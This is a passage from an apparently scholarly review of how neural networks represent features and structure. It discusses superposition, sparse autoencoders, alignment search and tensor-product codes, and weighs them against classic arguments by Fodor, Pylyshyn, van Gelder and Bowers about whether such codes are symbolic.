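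With five equally important features, two hidden units and each feature active 5 per cent of the time, training produced the regular pentagon. When the experimenters made one feature much rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

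*Ŵ*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature gets two-fifths of a dimension and five features fill two dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden units, the shares clustered at a few such fractions instead of spreading out evenly. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, where each feature gets half a dimension, were stable over a wide range of sparsity.

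The result shows that a network can learn, through ordinary training, to store more features than it has units. The evidence is unusually clear because the experimenters made the features themselves and knew the right answer. But they also chose to make the features sparse, and they write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

Features in a language model may fail to be at right angles for another reason. Bau contrasts the toy models with a 2024 paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, who argue that concepts that can vary freely are at right angles if one measures angles properly. In place of the ordinary product of two vectors *γ* and *γ*′, they use

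$$\gamma^{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'$$

where the covariance comes from the vectors that the model uses to choose its output words. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions behind their proofs. Even if the proofs hold, the correction can't replace superposition as an explanation in every case. A new way of measuring angles can make two slanted directions in a plane perpendicular, but it can't make five directions in a plane perpendicular to one another.

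### Sparse autoencoders

For a real network, there is no list of true features, and researchers have to find the directions. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the recorded activity *h* of one layer. Its encoder turns *h* into a longer list of activities *f*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

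$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which favours representing each pattern with few active units. Each column of *W*_d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and researchers usually fix its length at 1.

For the five features in a plane, an autoencoder could have five hidden units, each with a bias of −0.45 and encoder weights equal to 1.45 times one feature's direction. When one feature is active, its unit has an activity of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and the neighbouring units have 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45 ≈ 0. The hidden units' activities are therefore a localist code for the features, computed from a distributed one. This doesn't make the original network localist, because the autoencoder is a tool for observing the network, which runs without it.

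The loss can also be lower for the wrong description. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the true description has a total activity of 2. The false description, feature 2 at a strength of 0.62, reconstructs the pattern equally well and incurs less than a third of the penalty on activity.

The method can also give misleading results when a code has no superposition. Suppose a layer has six perpendicular directions, three for colours and three for shapes, and each object is the sum of one colour and one shape. An autoencoder with six hidden units would need two of them per object, for a total activity of 2. An autoencoder with nine could have one unit for each coloured shape, with a direction halfway between the colour and the shape. That unit alone would reconstruct the object exactly, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on activity therefore favours Thorpe's local code,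 even though the network represents objects by combining colours with shapes. An autoencoder unit for "red circle" is thus weak evidence that the network has such a feature.

The early evidence for sparse autoencoders was modest in scale. In a 2023 study of a language model by Bricken and colleagues, one author rated 162 items, a mix of the model's own units and directions from an autoencoder, and found the directions much more interpretable. Individual units are still useful, as Arora and colleagues' more recent results on singular and plural verbs show.

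### Units and directions in front of human judges

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 481 participants and images instead of text, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (first published in 2024 as *Local vs distributed representations: What is the right basis for interpretability?* and retitled in a 2026 revision). They took 80 units from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and found a partner direction for each unit.

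To find the partner, they collected the 300 images that activated the unit most and recorded the whole layer's activity for each one. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each recorded pattern as a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, with no negative numbers. They extracted ten directions and kept the one that was strongest in the most images.

They preferred this method to sparse autoencoders because an autoencoder's results depend heavily on its training settings, and because its directions can have negative components, while activity after a ReLU is never negative. The second reason applies to directions that are added together to form a pattern of activity. A direction used only to read information from a pattern can reasonably have negative weights, as the colour direction in the rotated code does.

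In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or its partner direction, and nine contrasting images. Two new images appeared between the two sets, and the participant had to pick the one that belonged with the strongly activating set. Chance accuracy was 50%.

The first experiment, which followed a standard procedure, had a flaw. If the strongly activating images all showed fish and the others showed dogs, a participant could pick the fish without noticing that the unit responded to, say, scales. In the other two experiments, the contrasting images came from the same or related categories, but the authors' inspection of the trials suggests that this only partly solved the problem.

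| Experiment | Network | Correct with units | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the advantage of directions grew in deeper layers. Changing a direction affected the networks' decisions at least as much as changing the matching unit, so the directions were relevant to those decisions as well as easy to recognise.

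Participants were right about three-quarters of the time with single units, well above chance, so the results don't support the view that single units mean nothing. The directions also had some advantage by design, since the method fitted them to common patterns in the images and then selected one of ten, while the units were just a sample. Researchers would use directions this way in practice, but it means the study compared fitted directions with unfitted units. The study also tested factorisation on images, so it provides little evidence about sparse autoencoders on text.

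Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each direction was spread over units, on a scale from 0 for an even spread over the whole layer to 1 for a single unit. The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them and absent from the rest would score 0.40. So the patterns that participants recognised most easily typically involved many units. The spread also affected which network appeared more interpretable. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when participants judged directions, but there was no significant difference when they judged units.

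### Swapping activity along a direction

People may recognise what a direction responds to even if the network uses it for something else. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, directly tests how the network uses a direction. Researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps by which the network solves a task, then search for directions that behave like the quantities in those steps.

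The test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of its activity. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, and replaces the same part of its activity with the recorded activity. If that part carries the hypothesised quantity, the output should change exactly as it would if one changed that quantity in the hypothesised steps. The share of swaps with the predicted result is the interchange intervention accuracy.

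Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units mix the inputs by a rotation of 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the output is above zero:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \quad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first hidden unit carries the first input, and we test it with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the unit's activity on the base with its activity on the source should then make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. The unit's activity rises from −0.34 to 0.60, but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis fails.

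Activity along the direction 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ always equals the first input, because this direction undoes the rotation. If the experimenter swaps the activity along it and leaves the activity along the perpendicular direction unchanged, the hidden pattern becomes the one for (1, 1), and the output rises to 0.08, which counts as "true". An experimenter who tested only units would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't represent its two inputs separately.

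In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They expected the network to determine whether each pair matches and then compare the two results.

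In a first hidden layer of 16 units, one direction for each match gave 88 per cent accuracy, and two directions for each gave 97 per cent. A search over groups of units reached 60 per cent, where chance is about 50 per cent. Further tests found no evidence that the directions for the first match merely stored the first object's identity, so the network had apparently learned the abstract relation "same".

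The second experiment shows why such further tests are necessary. A language model had to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, as when "in a taxi" becomes "in a car". The search found a set of 256 directions that behaved perfectly like the relation between the two words. But the set turned out to contain two separate parts, one for the identity of each word, so it stored the pair of words and did not represent whether one implies the other.

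A set of 256 directions in a layer of 768 units is also very different from a single interpretable axis. The set can hold a lot of information, and a perfect score shows that the relevant quantity is somewhere in that information.

### The trouble with unrestricted maps

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations. Some researchers want to allow curved, non-linear maps as well, since networks may store some information in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if there is no limit on the map, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs produce different patterns in every layer and that each layer has some pattern for every possible output.

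Code B for coloured shapes illustrates why. No weighted sum of its two units separates circles from squares. But a map that can rename patterns freely can change 01 to 10, 00 to 01 and 10 to 00, which turns code B into code A, with one unit for colour and one for shape. Another such map could just as easily produce a unit for any other way of dividing the four objects. If the observer may use such maps, the meaning found in a code comes largely from the observer's choice of map.

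The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments also included networks that do not. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and the task of identifying who received something. For example, if Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, the answer is Juana. With non-linear maps, models of every size passed the test perfectly before any training, when their weights were still random, including the two smallest, which never learn the task.

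Rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only after full training. But rotations can also score above chance in an untrained network if it is large enough, as Geiger and colleagues found in networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their 16-number input.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma, because they see strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a method restricted to rotations will miss those concepts. They are right that the restriction is an assumption, but there is a reason for it. A unit adds up weighted inputs, so the next unit can use a property that lies along a direction in a single step. If extracting a property takes a deep non-linear map, the network itself may never extract it.

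### Whether directions keep the 1986 definition

A direction with many non-zero weights is a pattern over many units, and the strength of the pattern shows how much of the feature is present. If many directions use the same units, each unit also helps represent many features, so both clauses of the 1986 definition of distributed representation hold, with features as the entities. Hinton and colleagues mostly gave microfeatures their own units. In the work on directions, microfeatures are patterns too, an option McClelland and Rumelhart had left open in 1985.

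In this sense, the move to directions applies the old definition one level down. It also answers the argument that a distributed code can't have meaningful parts, since those parts can be directions instead of units.

The 1986 definition is less informative for a layer without a privileged basis. It counts units, and in such a layer one can change the count by rotating the axes and adjusting the next weights, without changing anything the network does. Olah's distinction between composition and superposition depends on the number of features per dimension and the combinations that can occur, which stay the same under rotation. His distinction replaces the 1986 one for these layers, while both are useful in layers where the activation function gives units a special status.

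The no-meaning condition can also apply to directions. When several features may be active at once, a single direction in a superposed code can be as ambiguous as Thorpe thought a single unit was. If features lie at right angles, one can interpret the reading along each direction without looking at the others. But in the pentagon, a reading of 0.62 along direction 2 may come from feature 2 at partial strength or from features 1 and 3 together.

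A network's architecture fixes its units, so two researchers can agree on which ones there are, but a list of directions depends on the method used to find them and the method's settings. Different parts of a network may also respond to different directions in the same activity. Suppose a layer represents each animal as a sum of attributes. One later unit may respond to everything furry, and another only to cats. The first is easy to describe with a list of attributes and the second with a list of animals, and neither list has to be the only correct one for that layer.

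## Whether interpretable units are symbols

Roy also concludes that the cells he counts as meaningful are symbols. In his 2017 article, he compares a localist neuron to a unit of computer memory assigned to a variable, which may be as abstract as "bird" or as concrete as a short line at one angle. He calls the neuron a symbol in the computing sense because it sends a signal to other neurons for further processing when it fires, and because its firing correlates with stimuli in the outside world.

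The comparison with a variable is loose. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) defines variable binding as the ability to associate abstract variables with specific values. For example, a program that doubles *x* works for any number because *x* can take any number as its value. Roy's neuron for birds is closer to a label. It can signal that a bird is present, but nothing in his account lets the brain use the same neuron for a fish a minute later.

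### Meaning and combination

Classical theories of the mind require symbols to combine by rules as well as to have meanings. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known attack on connectionism, Fodor and Pylyshyn require mental representations to have a combinatorial structure, in which simple symbols form larger expressions whose meanings depend on their parts and how those parts are arranged. Their main evidence is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, which is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order.

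On this view, an interpretable unit is ordinary. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that connectionist models are full of labelled units, and that a unit's label gives the content of the state the network is in when that unit is active. Both sides accept that there are representations, but they disagree about whether the representations have parts that combine. In a note, Fodor and Pylyshyn add that the choice between localist and distributed codes will usually matter little to their argument.

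In the interactive activation model, the unit for *time* has a clear meaning and receives excitation from a unit for *t*, but it doesn't contain a *t*. By contrast, the "A" in a classical expression such as "A & B" is part of the expression. The model's unit for the *t* in *time* also isn't a symbol for the letter, because nothing in the network connects it with the unit for the *t* in *salt*.

In his 2017 article, Bowers also separates the dispute over localist codes, which is about whether one can interpret single units, from the dispute over symbols, which is about whether parts keep their identity in different contexts. For example, DOG and GOD contain the same three letters, but in a code with separate letter units for each position, they share only the unit for the middle O.

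| Code | Do parts combine by rules? | Model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localist | No | Interactive activation model | Each word has a unit, but a letter has a different unit in every position |
| Localist | Yes | Davis's model of word recognition | Each letter has one unit for all positions, and its level of activity gives its place in the word |
| Distributed | No | Hinton's family-tree network | Each person is a pattern over six units, but nothing connects Colin in a question with Colin as an answer |
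| Distributed | Yes | Smolensky's tensor products | Items and positions are both patterns, and one rule binds any item to any position |

A model by the psychologist Colin Davis shows how a localist code can be symbolic. The words SALT, SLAT and LAST activate the same four letter units, with earlier letters more active. Suppose activity starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 with each letter. HOLE then gives H, O, L and E activities of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In CATHOLE the same units have activities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The differences between the letters' activities are the same in both, so a network that has learned HOLE can also recognize it in CATHOLE. A network with position-specific letter units can't, because H in first position and H in fourth activate different units.

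Since all four combinations exist, recordings of interpretable cells can't show that the brain is symbolic. Roy would also need evidence that the cells keep their meaning when they are part of different larger structures.

### Symbols built from patterns

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues hoped to keep much of the symbolic tradition. They saw distributed codes as a way to build semantic networks, which link concepts by labelled relations, and production systems, which consist of if-then rules. They expected such codes to add abilities that a conventional computer can't easily provide, such as retrieving an item from part of its description and selecting the rule that best fits a situation. A theorist who works with rules can treat these abilities as basic operations. Some other properties don't fit into the rules at all. For instance, a network can apply many rules at once, each to the degree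 that it fits.

Hinton and colleagues also saw that structure was a problem for distributed representations. If different items are alternative patterns over the same units, a whole and its parts can't all be present at once. They proposed combining each part's identity with its role, such as "chimpanzee" with "the one who likes", into a single new pattern. The pattern for the whole is the sum of these combinations, plus some extra features. A combined pattern doesn't contain the original pattern for "chimpanzee", so the network needs a way to get from one to the other. They compared the combined patterns to pointers, the addresses that let a program refer to a large structure without copying it. They considered the essence of symbol processing to be the ability to expand a part into a full structure and compress it again.

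Smolensky's 1988 subsymbolic account gives symbols a smaller role by replacing a single symbol with many subsymbols that each have a finer content. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this was not new, because classical theories of speech sounds, vision and word meaning had long broken concepts down into features. They are right that fine-grained features don't favour either classical or connectionist theories.

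But Smolensky's view also concerns how the mind processes these contents. In his 1990 paper, he writes that discrete symbols are embedded in a continuous system, and that symbol manipulation can only approximate that system's flexible processes. On this view, a network that has represented the grammatical structure of a sentence should then satisfy many soft constraints (preferences that other preferences can outweigh) in parallel, rather than apply rules one after another. He thought that a network that merely implemented a symbol system might be faster and tolerate more hardware faults, but would be "just as brittle".

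### A tensor product by hand

For this programme, Smolensky needed to represent structure without giving each position its own units. Most earlier networks had a separate pool of units for each position. NETtalk, for example, read seven letters at a time through seven pools. Smolensky compared such pools to the registers of a computer, and wanted positions to be represented by distributed patterns as well.

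In his scheme, an item is a *filler* and its position is a *role*. Both are lists of numbers. The tensor product of a filler *f* and a role *r* multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and the representation of a structure is the sum of these products:

$$M = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Take two letters, A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1), and two roles, (0.6, 0.8) for first position and (0.8, −0.6) for second. Simply adding the letters gives (2, 0) for both AB and BA, so the order is lost. With the roles, AB becomes

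$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The four numbers are the activities of four units. Multiplying the matrix by the first role gives the first letter. The top row gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, so the result is (1, 1), which is A. Multiplying by the second role gives (1, −1), which is B. The recovery is exact because the two roles have length 1 and lie at right angles.

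| String | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| AB | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| BA | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| BB | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

No unit stands for A, for B or for a position. Units 1 and 2 never change, because both letters begin with a 1. Units 3 and 4 respond to mixtures of letter and position. In this small example, unit 4 happens to be positive whenever A comes first, but this depends on the numbers chosen for the roles. With the roles (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), unit 4 is zero for both AA and BB, so it no longer identifies the first letter, although the structure can still be fully recovered.

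In Ferrone and Zanzotto's terms, this code is decodable but not human-interpretable. The next layer of a network can decode it easily. A unit that adds 0.6 times the activity of unit 3 to 0.8 times the activity of unit 4 gets 1 if the string starts with A and −1 if it starts with B.

The scheme also degrades gradually when it is overloaded. With two numbers per role, only two roles can be at right angles to each other. If we add a third letter, another A, with the role (1, 0), reading the second position gives (1.8, −0.2) instead of (1, −1). This still matches B better than A, with a dot product of 2.0 for B and 1.6 for A, and the other two positions are also read correctly. Adding more letters would eventually cause errors.

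### Van Gelder's argument against distributed symbols

Van Gelder accepted that networks can represent structure this way but denied that the results are symbols. The first half of his argument comes from van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, and the second from his thesis of the same year, *Distributed Representation*. Together they give the following argument:

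1. In a symbolic scheme, an expression literally contains a token (a concrete instance) of each symbol from which it is built.
2. A genuinely distributed representation superposes its contents, so the same units or weights represent all of them at once.
3. When contents are superposed, no part of the representation is a token of just one of them.
4. Genuinely distributed representations are therefore not symbolic.

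Van Gelder bases the requirement that expressions contain their symbols on the writings of classical theorists. Newell and Simon, who formulated the symbolic approach in computer science, described an expression as symbol tokens in some physical relation, such as being next to one another. Van Gelder calls this concatenative composition. He contrasts it with functional composition, which requires only general, reliable procedures for building an expression from its parts and taking it apart again.

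Van Gelder's example of the functional kind uses Gödel numbers, which code logical formulas as whole numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and *P* has the number 5, then "not *P*" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factoring 1944 recovers the 3 and the 5, but neither digit appears in the numeral. Van Gelder puts Smolensky's tensor products in the same class. He concludes that, for a connectionist, a representation of structure need not itself be structured.

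One can object that the requirement is too strict. If a symbol only has to keep its identity and combine by rules, functional composition is enough, and the tensor code for AB is symbolic. Van Gelder anticipated this objection and thought it gave up the classical explanation of behaviour, in which the tokens themselves cause what the machine does next. Without such tokens, a theorist needs another account of how the system uses the parts.

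In a tensor product representation, the parts of a structure can affect later processing directly, even though no unit is set aside for them. For example, a unit in the next layer can recover the first letter of AB with two weights, whereas recovering the parts of 1944 takes a factoring procedure. Both are cases of functional composition, so that label alone doesn't tell us whether a system can use the structure it represents.

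The claim that superposed contents have no tokens of their own depends on what counts as a part. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix for AB has A in its first column and B in its second. Each position then has its own two units, as in NETtalk, so the code is concatenative by van Gelder's standard. Replacing these roles with the slanted ones only changes the axes. The pattern (1, 1) is still present, but along two directions instead of on two units. Van Gelder allows a token to be some "part or feature" of the expression. If a direction counts as a feature, the slanted code contains its symbols too. It's hard to see why a direction shouldn't count in a layer whose units have no special status.

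His definition of "distributed" is also narrower than the usual one. The 1986 patterns for the chimpanzee and the onion it likes are both distributed in the usual sense, yet each is an intact token in its own group of units. The argument doesn't apply to them because it depends on the strong form of superposition, in which no part of the code represents only one content.

Van Gelder's distinction helps with Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge that connectionists must either do without structured representations or implement a classical system, because functional composition offers a third option. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, add that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement.

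### Bowers on generalising beyond the training data

By 2017 the dispute had moved from definitions to performance. Bowers argued that networks without symbols fail outside their training space, that is, whenever a test item has features that were absent from their training on that task. His standard example, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is the rule "repeat what you are given". Someone who has learned the rule from the spoken words "one" and "two" can immediately apply it to a picture of a duck, which shares no features with either word.

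Bowers thought that many successes of PDP networks were less impressive than they looked. Botvinick and Plaut built a network that recalled lists of six letters, and over 99.9 per cent of the lists it was tested on had not appeared in training. But training had included every letter in every position. When the experimenters kept particular letters out of particular positions during training, the network did poorly on lists with those letters in those positions. A model by Sibley and colleagues was supposed to capture what CAT, SCAT and CATS have in common. Critics showed that it couldn't recognise a familiar word in a new position, and Sibley and colleagues agreed.

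Larger networks had the same problem. In 2016 Graves and colleagues trained deep networks on tasks such as finding the shortest route through a graph, then tested them on a map of the London Underground. Standard networks failed to transfer what they had learned. A network with an external memory, which could store items separately and treat them as the values of variables, did much better.

These results also bear on Roy's claim. Bowers had trained recurrent networks very similar to Botvinick and Plaut's on sequences and found localist units in them. So a network can develop units for individual items and still belong to a type that generalises badly to new positions. Any advantage of interpretable units is therefore different from the one that classical theorists expect from symbols.

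Bowers concluded that this kind of generalisation requires codes that keep their identity across contexts and can take on different roles. He also concluded that networks need special resources to achieve it, such as extra circuits, a dedicated memory, or neurons that signal a link by firing in synchrony. His evidence came from networks that predate current language models. Later work has treated the two conclusions differently.

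### Symbol-like mechanisms in language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something close to variables in Llama3-70B, which has no built-in symbol system. They identified three kinds of attention head that the model uses to continue abstract patterns. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads convert each word into an abstract variable, based on how the word relates to the others. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable in the pattern. In the late layers, retrieval heads look up the word that belongs to the predicted variable.

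In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on patterns of the form ABA or ABB. For example, the right continuation of "sun cup sun, hat pen" is "hat", and that of "sun cup cup, hat pen" is "pen". In a standard transformer, three heads in the first layer attended from the third word to the earlier word that matched it. Their output was nearly the same for all ABA examples, whatever the words were. The later steps differed from those in Llama, which uses separate heads to continue the pattern and look up the word. The small network gradually rotated its activity until the right word was in the position from which the output is read.

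To test whether a network used this code, Li and Webb averaged its activity at the third word separately over many ABA examples and many ABB examples. They then gave it a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its activity at that word, and added the ABB average. If the network relies on the abstract role, it should now give the answer for ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes this way.

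| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with little variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of words that could fill either role | Near 0% when none could | 98% when all could |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% with 50 words | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |

The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent in two cases and was about 90 per cent in the third. Even plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention, developed the same signature. Some networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without the mechanism, then acquired it when training continued long after their accuracy had levelled off.

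In another test, Li and Webb trained networks with each word in a fixed role, then reversed the roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed, showing the kind of generalisation that Bowers thought ordinary networks couldn't achieve. This doesn't fit perfectly with the other experiment, where fixing every word's role brought the flip rate close to zero. Different vocabularies or later measurement may explain the discrepancy, or the networks in this test may have solved the task another way.

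On the whole, these results support Bowers's view that context-independent codes help with generalisation. They count against his view that someone has to build in special machinery, since varied training data was enough. But the task is very simple, and a flip rate for two patterns is weak evidence of how a network handles a long argument.

Programming gives a more direct example of variables. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) examines how Qwen2.5-7B represents the variables *a* to *z* in 1,000 random programs. In layer 20, every occurrence of a variable falls into the same tight cluster regardless of the code around it, as would be expected if the variable kept its identity across contexts. But the analysis used only the 30 dimensions that best distinguished the variables, which by itself favours clear clusters. The result also concerns the variables' names more than their values.

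McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a team that includes Smolensky, tested directly for tensor products. A plain sum of features would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, so McCoy and colleagues looked for fillers bound to roles. They chose a set of roles, such as subject, verb and object, and fitted a vector to each filler and each role so that this formula came as close as possible to the network's own activity:

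$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

*W* and *b* can stretch, rotate and shift the whole space. The researchers then replaced the network's activity with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answer.

The fit was good in small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters, and in seven language models. The most demanding tests used GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. When McCoy and colleagues replaced its activity for the input in every layer, its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. A formula that gave all items the same role did badly on the letter tasks that depend on order, and one with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than one with 21 roles based on position.

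The formula also allowed precise edits. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the product for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90 per cent. Each edit changed every number in the vectors it was applied to, so an experimenter looking for a unit for "polite" or for "subject" would have missed how the model encoded the sentence.

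McCoy and colleagues also tested whether fillers and roles are separate parts. The network could have an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "C in third place" and "C in fourth place", and the formula might have memorised them. To check this, they left certain pairs out when fitting the formula. If the pairs were unrelated, the formula could only guess how to place the missing items, and with three items it would be right one time in six. It did far better for nearly all the networks, so what it had learned about C in other places also held in the new one. GPT-OSS on arithmetic was an exception.

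*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adopts the same hypothesis for language models in general and uses it to explain why a range of interpretability methods work. The models may not have exactly the roles in the formula. McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves, and a formula can still fit if it makes finer distinctions than the network does. The result also describes the finished vectors, not how the model produces them, since language models contain no component that computes a tensor product.

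McCoy and colleagues see their results as support for Smolensky's old position that networks approximate symbol systems but don't match them exactly. They point out that the edits failed about one time in ten, but this isn't strong evidence, because errors in the fitted formula would have the same effect. Stronger evidence comes from a separate network they trained to reconstruct a complex sentence from the activity of GPT-OSS at the final full stop. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time with the real activity and 96 per cent with the formula's version, which it had never seen in training. The formula apparently kept the structure that the separate network relied on and removed noise.

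Even if a representation is built from parts that combine, the network may not be able to combine them in new ways. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may create combinable codes only for the combinations it includes. In word vectors, the sum that leads from "king" to "queen" works only because training put "queen" where the sum lands, and if the word had never occurred in training, no word would be there.
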